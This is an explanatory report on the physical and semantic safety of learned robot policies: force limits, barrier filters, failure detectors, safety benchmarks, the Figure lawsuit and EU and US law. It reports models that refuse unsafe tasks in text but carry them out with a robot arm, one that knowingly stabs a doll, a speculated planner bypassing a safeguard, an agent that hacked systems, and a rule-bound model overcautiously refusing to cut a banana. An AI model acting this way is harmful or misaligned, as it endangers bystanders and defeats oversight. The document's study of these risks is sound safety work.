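A free hand can take a faster impact because it is light and the arm pushes it aside. A trapped hand can't move away, so the calculation has to use the arm's full 12 kilograms, and the limit for lasting pressure is half the limit for a brief impact. Even 0.15 metres a second is optimistic, because the formula leaves out the force the motors keep applying after contact. A robot reaching for objects on a table near people's hands would therefore have to move very slowly or detect contact very quickly, which makes it harder for robots to match human speed.

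The limits come from tests of when healthy adults start to feel pain, so they may not suit children or frail people. ISO 10218-2 doesn't cover robots used in places open to the public or to adults who aren't working there, so it excludes ordinary homes (ISO, 2025). Sharp objects need a separate limit on pressure, roughly 3 newtons per square millimetre for a fingertip. If a robot presses a knife point of 0.1 square millimetres into a finger with only 10 newtons, it exerts 100 newtons per square millimetre, over 30 times the limit.

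### Slowing down smoothly with a control barrier function

A safety layer that only stops the robot would keep interrupting it in a busy kitchen. A control barrier function slows the robot gradually instead. Engineers define a quantity $h$ that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of safety, then limit how fast it may shrink:

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The closer the robot is to the edge, the more slowly it may approach.

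Suppose a gripper moves straight towards a person who is standing still and has to stay at least 0.3 metres away. If the distance is $d$, then $h = d - 0.3$. When the gripper approaches at speed $v$, $h$ shrinks at the same rate, so the condition becomes

$$v \le \alpha(d - 0.3).$$

With $\alpha = 1$ per second, the gripper may approach at 1 metre a second from 1.3 metres away, at 0.5 from 0.8 metres and at 0.1 from 0.4 metres. At 0.3 metres it has to stop. The distance left before that limit shrinks no faster than $e^{-\alpha t}$, so in theory the gripper never crosses it. A larger $\alpha$ lets the robot work faster near people but requires harder braking. At 1 metre a second, the robot has to slow at 1 metre per second squared if $\alpha$ is 1, and at ten times that rate if $\alpha$ is 10.

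With a learned policy, the barrier works as a filter. At each control step, the filter looks for the command closest to the policy's output that still meets the condition:

$$\min_u \lVert u - u_{\text{policy}}\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha h(x),$$

where $x$ is the state of the robot and the scene and $u$ is the command sent to the motors. If the policy's command is already safe, the filter leaves it alone. It doesn't need to know how the policy chose the command, so it works for a network with billions of parameters.

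The filter needs data on where the person is, how fast they are moving and how the robot responds to commands. If the cameras overestimate the distance by 10 centimetres, the gripper stops 20 centimetres from the person instead of 30. If a stack of towels hides the person's hand, the filter can't protect that hand. The robot's shape also changes whenever it picks something up, so the filter has to account for the far end of a broom or the handle of a pan.

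The guarantee also fails if no command can meet the condition. If the person walks towards the gripper at 1 metre a second, the limit becomes $v \le \alpha(d-0.3) - 1$. At 0.8 metres this is −0.5, so the gripper has to back away at half a metre a second, which it can't do if there is a cupboard behind it.

A filter can also make the policy work less well, because holding the arm back can put the robot in situations that the demonstrations don't cover. A robot that is safe around people could therefore fail more often at its task when they are nearby, so companies should test it with the filter on. Distance is also a poor measure of some hazards. A robot can put a hot pan on the edge of a table while everyone is well outside the distance limit, and a child can pull it down a minute later.

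### Why a humanoid can't just switch off

An emergency stop on an industrial arm cuts power to the motors while brakes hold the joints in place. A two-legged robot keeps its balance by constantly adjusting its legs, so without power it can fall. If a 1.7-metre robot toppled stiffly like a pole, the top of its head would hit the floor at

$$v = \sqrt{3gh} = \sqrt{3 \times 9.8 \times 1.7} \approx 7\ \text{metres a second},$$

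where $h$ is now the robot's height and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. That is 12 times the limit for chest contact in the example above, with far more mass behind it. A real robot's knees would probably buckle, which could make the fall slower, but anyone underneath it could still be badly hurt.

The robot could instead kneel or sit down before cutting the power. But this takes time and relies on the balance controller, which may be the part that has failed. In Figure's Helix 02, that controller is a learned network. The safest response depends on the situation. Cutting the power immediately makes sense if a standing robot is crushing someone's hand and nobody is in the way of its fall, but not if it is carrying a pan down the stairs behind someone. A wheeled base that stays upright without power avoids this problem, but it can't climb stairs.

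Safety standards don't yet fully cover these machines. A study group at the engineering association IEEE (2025) found that most existing robot standards are written for robots that are fixed in place or stable when standing still. According to The Robot Report, the group wants test methods, measurable criteria for stability, and rules for how a robot should behave when it falls.

ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced, is meant to fill part of this gap. Its development began in July 2025, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a parts maker that takes part in the work. In June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation, so it still had to pass a wider vote before publication. The German standards body DIN says a European project to adopt it began in January 2026.

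The draft covers legged and self-balancing wheeled robots in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It doesn't cover robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls. A second part will cover how companies install the robots for particular jobs. Neither part will cover household robots, so a humanoid that folds laundry in someone's home will need a different standard.

### Detecting failures before they cause harm

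A speed limit doesn't stop a robot from missing the cup while slowly pouring boiling water. To catch failures like this, researchers are developing detectors that monitor the policy itself and raise an alarm when an attempt seems to be going wrong.

*SAFE* (2025) describes a small network that reads a vision-language-action model's internal features and calculates a failure score at every step, in less than a millisecond. The network learns from recordings of successful and failed attempts. The researchers tested it on 13 tasks with a real Franka arm, using 30 successes and 30 failures for each task. It raised an alarm when, for example, the policy froze or an object slipped out of the gripper.

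The researchers set the alarm threshold with a method called conformal prediction. They run the detector on successful attempts it didn't train on and record how high the score usually gets at each moment. They then set a threshold $\delta_t$ so that, for a new successful attempt,

$$P(s_t < \delta_t \text{ for all } t) \ge 1 - \alpha,$$

where $s_t$ is the failure score and $\alpha$ is now the false-alarm rate they are willing to accept. With $\alpha = 0.05$, at most 5% of successful attempts should set off the alarm. As *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) points out, this guarantee assumes that the new attempts resemble those used to set the threshold. A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen may not meet that condition, and this is where people need the alarm most.

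In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) used simulation to measure how much this matters. They set a detector similar to SAFE's to a 5% false-alarm rate, but the rate averaged 26.5% on tasks the detector hadn't been trained on. They also tested a much simpler alarm that measures how long it has been since the gripper last moved more than a centimetre.

| Policy | Failures detected by the simple alarm | False alarms on successful attempts | Highest rate worth accepting |
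|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 87.9% | 7.25% | 1.01% |
| π0.5 | 51.9% | 7.04% | 0.45% |

Even at the rates in the first row, about a third of all alarms would be false, because most attempts succeed. In 1,000 attempts, OpenVLA-OFT would fail about 137 times. The alarm would catch 121 of these failures and also interrupt 63 successful attempts.

The last column shows how rare false alarms would have to be for stopping and resetting the robot to save time overall. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues assume that a reset takes as long as ten typical successful attempts. By their figures for OpenVLA-OFT, a correct alarm saves about 9% of the time a reset takes, by ending an attempt that would have failed, while a false alarm wastes about 124% of that time. Each false alarm cancels out the time saved by about 14 correct ones.

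That calculation leaves out injuries, which would change the answer. If one correct alarm in a hundred prevented an injury that people considered as bad as 1,000 resets, each correct alarm would be worth ten resets on average, and even frequent false alarms would be acceptable. But in every failure in the study, the robot ran out of time, so the study doesn't show whether these alarms would detect dangerous movements.

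The alarms also came late. With OpenVLA-OFT, the simple alarm went off at step 133 of 220 on average. In 52 of 66 failures, the researchers found no point at which the policy had an even chance of recovering by carrying on. In the other 14, the last such point was typically around step 44. If the robot instead followed a fixed routine of pausing, letting go and pulling back before trying again, it had an even chance of recovering from at least one point in 33 of the 66 failures.

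Choosing the right response would be easier if the detector could identify the type of failure. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tested whether a detector could do this on a real robot. In familiar conditions, versions of the detector identified the correct type up to 57% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In unfamiliar conditions, accuracy was 13% to 22%, no better than guessing.

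*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) combines two warning signs that can be used without recorded failures. The first is that the policy's internal features are far from those in its training data. The second is that successive action chunks keep conflicting, as when one would move the arm over an obstacle and the next would move it under. On π0.5, the checks added one millisecond to a 77-millisecond computation. They worked very well on some of the six real tasks and much less well on others, such as a cup task that people had demonstrated in several different ways.

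The method can miss failures in which the policy is confident but wrong, such as when it ignores its instruction. Seligmann and colleagues warn against relying on it alone for safety around people. The warning probably applies to all of these detectors, because they learn to recognize failed or unusual attempts, and a robot can hit someone during an attempt that looks normal and succeeds. They are most useful alongside hard limits on speed and force, for catching failures that develop slowly, such as a loosening grip on a pan.

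### The Figure lawsuit and reported accidents

In the best-known dispute over whether a company took such limits seriously, Figure's former head of product safety, Robert Gruendel, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He alleges that Figure fired him that September, days after he warned executives that its robots could fracture a human skull.

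In *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs That New Robot Could*, Landymore reports the whistleblower Gruendel's claims about the robotics company Figure. Gruendel says that in impact tests, the Figure 02 robot moved at "super-human speed" and hit with 20 times the force that causes pain, which he estimated was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. He also says that a malfunctioning robot narrowly missed an employee and cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door, and that the chief engineer had a safety feature removed because he didn't like how it looked. Gruendel also alleges that Figure gutted a safety plan after showing it to investors.

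Figure says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and calls his allegations falsehoods that it will discredit in court. Thubron reports in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* that, according to Gruendel, the company instead cited a vague change in business direction when it dismissed him. He is seeking damages and a jury trial. No court had ruled on any of the claims when these reports appeared in November 2025.

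The claim about pain is at least physically plausible. ISO/TS 15066 gives the forehead a stiffness of 150,000 newtons per metre, a mass of 4.4 kilograms and a force limit of 130 newtons. If part of an arm with an effective mass of 5 kilograms hit it at 5 metres a second, the same spring formula gives a force of about 3,000 newtons, or 23 times the limit. But many industrial robots are strong enough to kill, and factories still use them safely behind fences. It matters more whether Figure's robots had reliable limits on speed and force when people were near them, which is unclear from the public reports.

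Two other widely reported cases from 2025 are also weak evidence about learned policies. In one, a former Tesla technician, Peter Hinterdobler, sought $51 million from Tesla and the robot maker FANUC, alleging that a conventional industrial arm struck him and knocked him unconscious in 2023 while he was helping to take it apart. In the other, a video that spread in May 2025 showed a Unitree H1 humanoid hanging from a small crane and suddenly thrashing its arms and legs with two people nearby. Apparently no one was injured, and the video alone can't show whether the cause was a learned policy, ordinary software or a faulty sensor.

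Well-documented injuries from robots running general-purpose learned policies are hard to find. This is weak evidence that these robots are safe, because few have worked close to people for long, and some of the most successful learned systems, such as Amazon's Vulcan arm, work in areas without people.

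## Whether a robot recognises danger in an instruction or a scene

A robot can move slowly, bump into nobody and still injure someone, for example by pouring bleach into a drink or leaving a towel on a hot stove. Limits on force and distance don't prevent this, because the robot would use the same movements to pour water or put a towel on a shelf. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) uses the term semantic safety for the common-sense rules against such actions. One such rule is not to serve peanuts to someone with a nut allergy. Nobody can list all these rules in advance, so the robot has to work out from the objects and the situation whether an action is dangerous.

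### The ASIMOV benchmark

Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind built ASIMOV, a benchmark that measures how well AI models recognise danger in an instruction or a scene. Many of its scenarios come from the records of about 100 American hospitals, which describe some 500,000 injuries a year. A language model turned these records into situations with safe and unsafe actions. In one, a school caretaker has just mopped a hallway and can put up warning signs or leave. Other scenarios start from ordinary pictures of homes and offices, to which an image model added a hazard such as a chainsaw. Each model judges whether an instruction is undesirable, and its score is how often it agrees with human raters. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 83.6%, where guessing would score about 50%.

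*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on a second version, ASIMOV-2.0. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury in a written scenario 92.3% of the time on average. The top models did worse at judging actions, correctly predicting how a proposed action would change the risk 74% of the time and how severe the likely injury would then be 66% of the time.

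Models also did worse when they had to spot danger in images. Claude Opus 4.1's accuracy at recognising risks was 27% lower with video than with text, and GPT-5's was 40% lower. In another test, models received a robot's physical limits, such as needing both arms for anything over 10 kilograms, and had to point to the objects in a picture that the robot could safely handle. Violation rates ranged from 38.6% to 75%, though models did better when they reasoned for longer.

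Gemini 2.5 Pro also had to name the last moment in each video when a robot could have prevented the injury, and it was off by about 0.75 seconds on average. An arm moving at 1 metre a second travels 75 centimetres in that time. Smaller models, which are fast enough to run on a robot, generally scored lower than large ones.

These models are more than a year old, and training can help. Jindal and colleagues used 200 examples to train a Gemini Robotics model to list the objects in a picture, check each one against the robot's limits and only then answer. The trained model had the lowest violation rate of all the models they compared, and its written reasoning was half as long as before.

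Google released the latest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, in July 2026. It tests a model that directs a robot's action model. Google DeepMind's *Evals* lists the four abilities tested: refusing tasks that break operating limits, stopping the robot if hardware fails or a person comes too close, holding back tasks the action model probably can't do, and asking for help when something is unclear. This is closer to a robot's real job than multiple-choice questions are. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 stopped a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work once the area was clear. But Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes its models' ability to detect people as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

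### Robot constitutions

Sermanet and colleagues also tested whether a robot constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language that developers put at the start of a model's input, improves the model's judgement. They had a language model write rules from the hazardous pictures, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being". The language model then looked for cases in which a rule would give a bad result and amended the rule. For example, the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human, which could stop a robot surgeon from operating, so the amended law requires the robot to minimise harm.

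The rules helped only a little in normal use. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 83.6% without a constitution, 85.1% with Asimov's original Three Laws, and 87.7% with the constitution that did best overall. This gain may partly come from the wording of the test. With a constitution, the model was asked whether an instruction broke the rules, which is less ambiguous than whether it was undesirable.

Detailed rules helped much more when the researchers deliberately gave the model bad values. Its score then rose from 33.6% without a constitution to 80.9% with the best one. That constitution is about 298,000 characters long, the length of a short novel, so it is slow to process and hard for people to review. A 32-rule constitution of about 12,500 characters did nearly as well across the tests with and without bad values.

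Rules can also make a model too cautious. In a live test, the model objected to cutting a banana because it classified the banana as fragile.

### Refusing in text and complying with an arm

A model that judges a described scene correctly may still act dangerously in it. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven leading language models the same five unsafe tasks in text and through a two-armed robot. The tasks included putting a can of compressed air on a burner and a power bank in a pot of water. The table shows how often the models refused, with the robot in simulation.

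| What the model had to do | Refusals |
|---|---|
| Give a user step-by-step instructions | 73% |
| Write a plan, having been told that it controls a robot | 84% |
| Write a program that moves the robot | 25% |
| Move the grippers, using camera images | 19% |
| Move the grippers, with a list naming the objects | 18% |
| Set the joint angles, using camera images | 19% |

Missing information doesn't explain the drop in refusals. When the models wrote a plan for the burner task, they refused in 51 of 70 samples. When they had the same list of objects but also controlled the grippers, they never refused.

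The results were similar on a real robot, where six of the models refused 18% of 612 trials with gripper control. GPT-5.6 Sol refused none of its trials on the robot, although it had refused every text request.

In the transcripts from the real robot, the most common problem was misidentifying the object. In other cases the model identified the object but didn't work out the consequences. No model mentioned pressure, explosion or fire in any of the 174 runs where it went along with the burner task, although the same models cite these hazards in text.

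More worryingly, a model sometimes understood the action and did it anyway. One task was to stab "the thing that's not the bread", and the only other possible target was a baby doll. In three attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol recognised the doll and stabbed it, although it had refused in every text sample. Complying may be reasonable because stabbing a doll hurts nobody, but the inconsistency suggests the model's refusals depend on the form of its output as well as on the harm.

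Five tasks with one wording each can't give a reliable refusal rate for robots in general. But every model refused less once it controlled the robot, and a much larger study found a similar effect without any robot. Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, compared 15,401 pairs of harmful requests that differed only in whether the model had to answer in text or mark something in the image. Models refused the marking requests less often, by 31 to 59 percentage points depending on the type of harm, and safety instructions in the prompt didn't eliminate the difference.

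Sun and colleagues used little or no adversarial prompting. Other researchers have deliberately induced robots controlled by language models to take harmful actions.

### What happens when a model learns to move

Those tests used general-purpose models that had not been trained to control robots. VLAs are trained to control robots, but the demonstrations they copy rarely show a robot refusing to do something.

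*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested VLAs on pairs of tasks that need nearly the same movements but differ in how dangerous they are. In one pair, the robot puts a power bank on either a tray or a cooktop. The researchers fine-tuned four VLAs on safe demonstrations only. As the models got better at the safe tasks, they got better at the dangerous ones too.

On a real Franka arm, π0 completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the unsafe ones. When it had to hand something to a soft mannequin representing a baby, it succeeded in 89% of safe trials and 82% of unsafe ones. π0 usually didn't refuse the unsafe tasks it failed. In simulation, it completed 33% of the unsafe tasks but reached the point just before the harm in 61%.

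Chen and colleagues didn't measure how often the original vision-language models refused, so the experiment doesn't show that robot training made the models stop refusing. The models may still have knowledge of the danger, but without it affecting the robot's movements. A separate vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-32B, recognised 77% of the unsafe cases on average across seven types of hazard, and wrongly flagged 10% of the safe ones. It caught every electrical and fire hazard but none of the risks to property, such as throwing away a wallet.

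Refusal training worked much better than safe-only training. The researchers generated examples in which the robot receives an unsafe instruction, moves towards the objects and then returns to its resting position. After training on equal numbers of these examples and safe demonstrations, π0 completed only 0.4% of the unsafe tasks on the real arm, and its success rate on safe tasks stayed about the same, at 47.4%.

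However, the refusal examples seem to cover the same tasks as the tests, so this mainly shows that a policy can learn to avoid hazards it has trained on. In simulation, the remaining failures mostly involved pairs that looked or sounded almost the same. The policy may therefore have learned which phrases and objects go with stopping, rather than why an action is dangerous.

### Training under safety constraints

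Reinforcement learning can include safety directly in the training objective. SafeVLA, a widely cited method, does this with constraints. The usual form is

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le b,$$

where $J_R$ is the policy's expected reward, $J_C$ is its expected safety cost and $b$ is the highest cost the developers accept. Training typically turns the constraint into a penalty, maximising $J_R - \lambda(J_C - b)$ and raising $\lambda$ while the cost is above the limit.

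*VLSA* (2025) argues that such a penalty is only a soft constraint. Suppose an accident counts as 1 and the limit is 0.01 per attempt. A policy that causes one accident in every 100 attempts meets the limit, and the formula does not stop the arm when an accident is about to happen. *VLSA* instead enforces explicit constraints while the robot is working, as a control barrier function does.

*ShieldVLA* (2026) keeps the constraint in training but adds a second network that estimates whether the robot can still avoid an unsafe state. Where it can, the policy learns to do the task, and near unsafe states it learns to recover. Across five benchmarks, this cut the total safety cost by 57% on average, and the success rate was 13 percentage points higher than SafeVLA's. A vision-language model scores how dangerous each situation looks, which saves human labelling, but the policy could inherit blind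 spots like the one about wallets.

*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, points out that a robot's unsafe exploration during reinforcement learning can have physical consequences. A chatbot can write thousands of dangerous answers during training without hurting anyone, as long as nobody acts on them. *SafeDojo* (2026) brings robot training closer to this by letting the policy practise inside a world model that predicts progress and the risk of collision.

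### What people can inspect

A chat model can refuse in words, and people can often read its reasoning, but an action expert outputs only movements. If an arm stops short of a cup, an observer can't tell whether the policy recognised a danger, lost sight of the cup or got stuck.

The request can also be hard to check. A filter can catch the instruction "pour the bleach into the cup", but GEN-1.5 and S1 can learn a task from a demonstration, which has no stated purpose. A video of someone pouring a clear liquid from an unlabelled bottle looks the same whether the liquid is water or a solvent. A second model could try to check the video for risks, but the leading models tested in ASIMOV-2.0 were much worse at recognising risks in video than in text.

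If the planner in a two-level robot writes each subtask as text, a person or another model can check it before the arm moves. Google DeepMind (2025) says Gemini Robotics 1.5 can also explain its thinking in natural language. But *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) notes that where the upper level passes on only internal numbers, as in Helix and GR00T N1, researchers would instead have to replace that level and see how the robot's behaviour changes.

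A plan can be readable and still not show the danger. A checker with no information about what is in the bottle would find "pick up the bottle" and "pour it into the cup" harmless. The fast policy may also depart from the plan, as when π0 picked up trash instead of a spoon. In the burner runs, a monitor searching for words about danger would have found none. The transcripts still let Sun and colleagues separate failures to recognise an object from failures to reason about it, which need different remedies.

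Slow decisions are another problem. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, a frontier model may take from several seconds to tens of seconds per decision, far too long to stop a moving arm. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) tested four language models as planners for a humanoid. Most couldn't work out how far to reduce the robot's speed, and the paper recommends leaving hard limits to fixed software.

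### Product safety or agent safety

Much of this looks like ordinary product safety. Sun and colleagues' robots most often failed because the model didn't recognise an object, and π0 stopped completing known unsafe tasks after suitable training. Manufacturers can deal with such problems by listing hazards, testing for them and limiting where the robot works. Google's ASIMOV benchmark has moved in this direction. The original version included science-fiction dilemmas, such as what a superintelligent AI with robot bodies should do when told to make as many paper clips as possible, while ASIMOV-2.0 concentrates on injuries and operating limits.

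A different worry about AI agents is that a capable planner could do harmful things nobody asked for. An unreleased OpenAI agent has already hacked several computer systems, and similar models now control robots. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* reports that GPT-6 Astra learned to handle objects with a real robot arm without demonstrations, by tracing each failure back to the step that caused it. A model that can find another way to grasp an object after failing might also find a way to bypass a safeguard that blocks its task. Ordinary product tests would easily miss this, because they look for known hazards.

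None of these robot studies shows a model pursuing a harmful goal of its own. In Sun and colleagues' tests, the models did what people told them to. Missed hazards and unreliable movements will therefore probably cause most injuries in the next few years, and product safety covers both well. A laundry-folding policy that can't plan also has little ability to get around a safeguard.

The concern about agents is more convincing for robots that use a frontier model as the planner. Text tests predicted very little about how those models behaved with an arm, so companies should test the planner and the robot together. They should also repeat the tests whenever they replace the planner, even if the arm and its action model stay the same.

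## Law and certification for robots that learn

In Europe, a company has to assess a machine's safety before selling it. This works best if the machine keeps behaving as it did during the assessment, like a welding arm that repeats one path for years. But a robot that learns may get new weights every few months, or learn a new task from a single video, as S1 does.

### What the Machinery Regulation requires

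The European Union's Machinery Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023) applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. Robots that reached the market under the directive before that date can stay on sale, according to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. Before selling a new robot, the manufacturer has to assess its risks, write technical documentation, declare that it meets the safety requirements and attach the CE mark. Manufacturers of most machines do this themselves, but for some categories they need an independent assessor, called a notified body.

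The manufacturer's risk assessment also has to cover software updates it already expects. A later change requires a new assessment if it is a "substantial modification", which means that it meets all of these conditions:

- The manufacturer didn't foresee or plan the change.
- The change creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- The machine then needs new guards or protective devices that involve changing its safety control system, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

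Suppose a customer retrains a box-packing robot to cut tape with a knife, a use the manufacturer hadn't planned for. If the robot now needs a light curtain connected to its safety controller, the retraining is a substantial modification. Retraining it to pack a different product at the same speeds probably isn't, even if every weight in the network changes. Judging a change by its hazards makes sense, but it requires predicting them, which is difficult with a learned policy.

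The regulation has extra requirements for control systems with "self-evolving behaviour or logic". These systems must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and it must always be possible to correct the machine to keep it safe. If software performs a safety function, the system must record its safety-related decisions and keep the records for a year.

Limiting a robot to a defined task is awkward when the robot is meant to be general-purpose. If the manufacturer defines the task as packing boxes, customers can't teach the robot to cook. If it defines the task as household chores, it has to assess the risks of every chore, including those that involve knives and hot oil. It could instead allow any task that involves only light objects that aren't hot or sharp. The robot would then have to recognise which objects those are, and even leading models do this unreliably.

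Some of the general requirements also affect learned robots. A lost network connection must not create a hazard, which matters for robots that run their model in the cloud. An emergency stop must not create additional risks, so a humanoid that falls over when it loses power needs another way to stop. Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must also communicate to operators what it is going to do and why. A policy that outputs only joint angles can't do this by itself.

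### When a robot needs an outside assessor

The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six categories that always need outside assessment. Four cover conventional equipment, such as lifts for servicing vehicles. The other two cover machine-learning systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that perform safety functions, one for systems sold separately and one for systems built into a machine. For a built-in system, the assessor examines only that system, not the whole robot.

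A safety function protects people from a risk, for example by stopping an arm when someone comes close. If a conventional scanner and safety controller do this, the policy that moves the arm has no safety function, so it doesn't need outside assessment, no matter how it learned. Person detectors and safety controllers are in a second list. The European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) confirms that manufacturers can assess products in that list themselves if they fully apply official standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

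This gives companies a good reason to keep learned models out of the safety system. But a conventional safety system wouldn't stop a robot from pouring bleach into a drink, and no outside assessor would have to check whether the policy might do that.

The law is less clear about a model with fixed weights that does perform a safety function. The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". Its introductory recitals exempt software "incapable of learning or evolving" and programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A person detector with fixed weights can no longer learn, but nobody programmed its rules. The recitals justify the stricter treatment of self-evolving systems by their data dependence, opacity, autonomy and connectivity, and at least the first two also apply to a network with fixed weights.

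CEN's *Gap-analysis of harmonised standards for machinery against the new Machinery Regulation* (2024), a set of webinar answers from the European standards body, supports a broad reading of "self-evolving". One answer suggests that people should consider a system self-evolving if they can't predict how it will react, though this matters only for safety functions. Intertek's *Self-evolving behaviour in machinery* also argues that models with fixed parameters may count as self-evolving. Intertek sells certification, so it would benefit from this interpretation.

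A model that learns in context seems even closer to "self-evolving", because the regulation refers to behaviour, not weights, and each new video changes what S1 does. Popa says that a model performing tasks absent from its training data is the case the regulation was written for. This reading fits the limit to a defined task, but S1 would need outside assessment only if it also performed a safety function.

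| Design | Does it need outside assessment? |
|---|---|
| A learned policy moves the arm, and a conventional safety system can stop it | Not for the policy |
| A model learns new tasks from videos, and a conventional safety system can stop it | Not for the model, but the limit to a defined task probably applies |
| A person detector stops the arm and keeps learning after delivery | Yes |
| A person detector with fixed weights stops the arm | Disputed |
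| A model learns new tasks from videos and is the only protection for people nearby | Probably |

Companies will probably have to interpret the rules on AI safety functions before official guidance is available. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that by November 2026 the editors of the Commission's guide had published four chapters but hadn't agreed on the one about AI safety functions. The Commission's guide won't be binding. National authorities will decide individual cases, and the EU Court of Justice will have the final word.

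The regulation might not cover home robots. It excludes household appliances that fall under the EU's rules for low-voltage or radio equipment, such as a washing machine with Wi-Fi. It doesn't define "household appliance", so it is unclear whether the exclusion applies to a humanoid robot that does housework.

### The AI Act and its new dates

The EU AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, including risk management, good training data, record-keeping and human oversight. Until July 2026, the EU planned to apply these requirements directly to safety-related AI in machines. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) removed machinery from most of the AI Act. The Commission now has to write similar requirements into the Machinery Regulation.

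| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 9 December 2026 | Deadline for EU countries to adopt the new product liability rules |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation applies |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk rules apply to listed uses, such as monitoring workers' performance |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules apply to AI in other regulated products, and the new AI requirements for machinery have to apply by then |

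Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* criticises the gap before August 2028, giving the example of a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person, with no record to show why. From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will require self-evolving safety systems to keep such records, so the article goes too far in saying that the regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations. But the regulation doesn't yet set standards for training data, and EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that no official machinery standards for AI were available in August. Until they are, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act.

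The new requirements may also fail to cover the policy itself. The AI Act's amended definition of a safety component includes AI whose failure endangers people, which could include a policy that moves a heavy arm. But under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, AI in a product is high-risk only if product law also requires outside assessment. A policy with a separate conventional safety system doesn't need that assessment, so it might not have to meet the high-risk requirements either.

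### Claims after an injury

The revised Product Liability Directive covers compensation when someone is hurt. It expressly treats software and AI as products, according to Mondaq's *When AI Gets A Body*. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, including models that run in the cloud.

An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. The court presumes a defect if the company refuses, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the person may only need to show that a defect or its role in the injury is likely.

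The directive requires courts to consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. Manufacturers can normally avoid liability for defects that arose after the sale, but not if the cause was a software update under their control. A robot company that sends out new weights therefore remains liable for any defects those weights cause.

### The United States and China

The United States has no general equivalent of the CE process. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration has no standard specific to robots. It relies on general rules, such as those on machine guards, and on employers' duty to protect workers from recognised serious hazards. These duties fall on the employer, not the company that trained the model.

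The Consumer Product Safety Commission doesn't approve home robots before sale. Companies have to report a defect within 24 hours of learning that it could create a substantial hazard, and the commission can seek a recall. These rules are the same whether or not a robot learns after delivery.

Lawsuits are therefore more important. A jury awarded the family of Robert Williams, the Ford worker, $10 million from the machine's manufacturer. Workers' compensation laws usually prevent employees from suing their employer, so lawsuits are more likely to target the robot's manufacturer and the model's developer.

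American courts have not settled whether to treat a model as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the design of Character.AI's chatbot app to proceed. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from September 2025, would classify AI systems as products under federal law.

China's policy for humanoids has relied mainly on guidance and standards. The industry ministry's 2023 guidance is largely a plan for building up the industry. In July 2024, organisations in Shanghai published voluntary guidelines that call for risk warnings and emergency procedures. A national framework for humanoid standards followed in early 2026, with safety and ethics as one of its six parts. It sets out which standards to write but doesn't itself limit what a robot may do. If a defective robot injures someone, China's Civil Code lets the victim claim against either the producer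 or the seller.

### One accident and three companies

Suppose a Dutch warehouse buys a bare robot arm from one company and adds a gripper. It rents a model from a second company, through a service like the one Physical Intelligence offers. The warehouse's staff record 20 hours of packing, fine-tune the model on the recordings and start using the robot in March 2027. In May, the arm crushes a visiting delivery driver's hand against the packing table.

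Under the Machinery Regulation, a warehouse that adds a gripper and a policy to a bare robot arm is the manufacturer, because it has built a machine for its own use. The bare arm is "partly completed machinery", since it can't do a specific job by itself. The arm's maker has to supply assembly instructions and document which safety requirements the arm meets. The warehouse has to assess the finished robot, including the gripper and the policy, and attach the CE mark.

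If the warehouse had instead bought a complete packing robot and changed just its policy, the warehouse would become the manufacturer only if the change was a substantial modification. Someone who modifies a robot at home for their own use never becomes its manufacturer.

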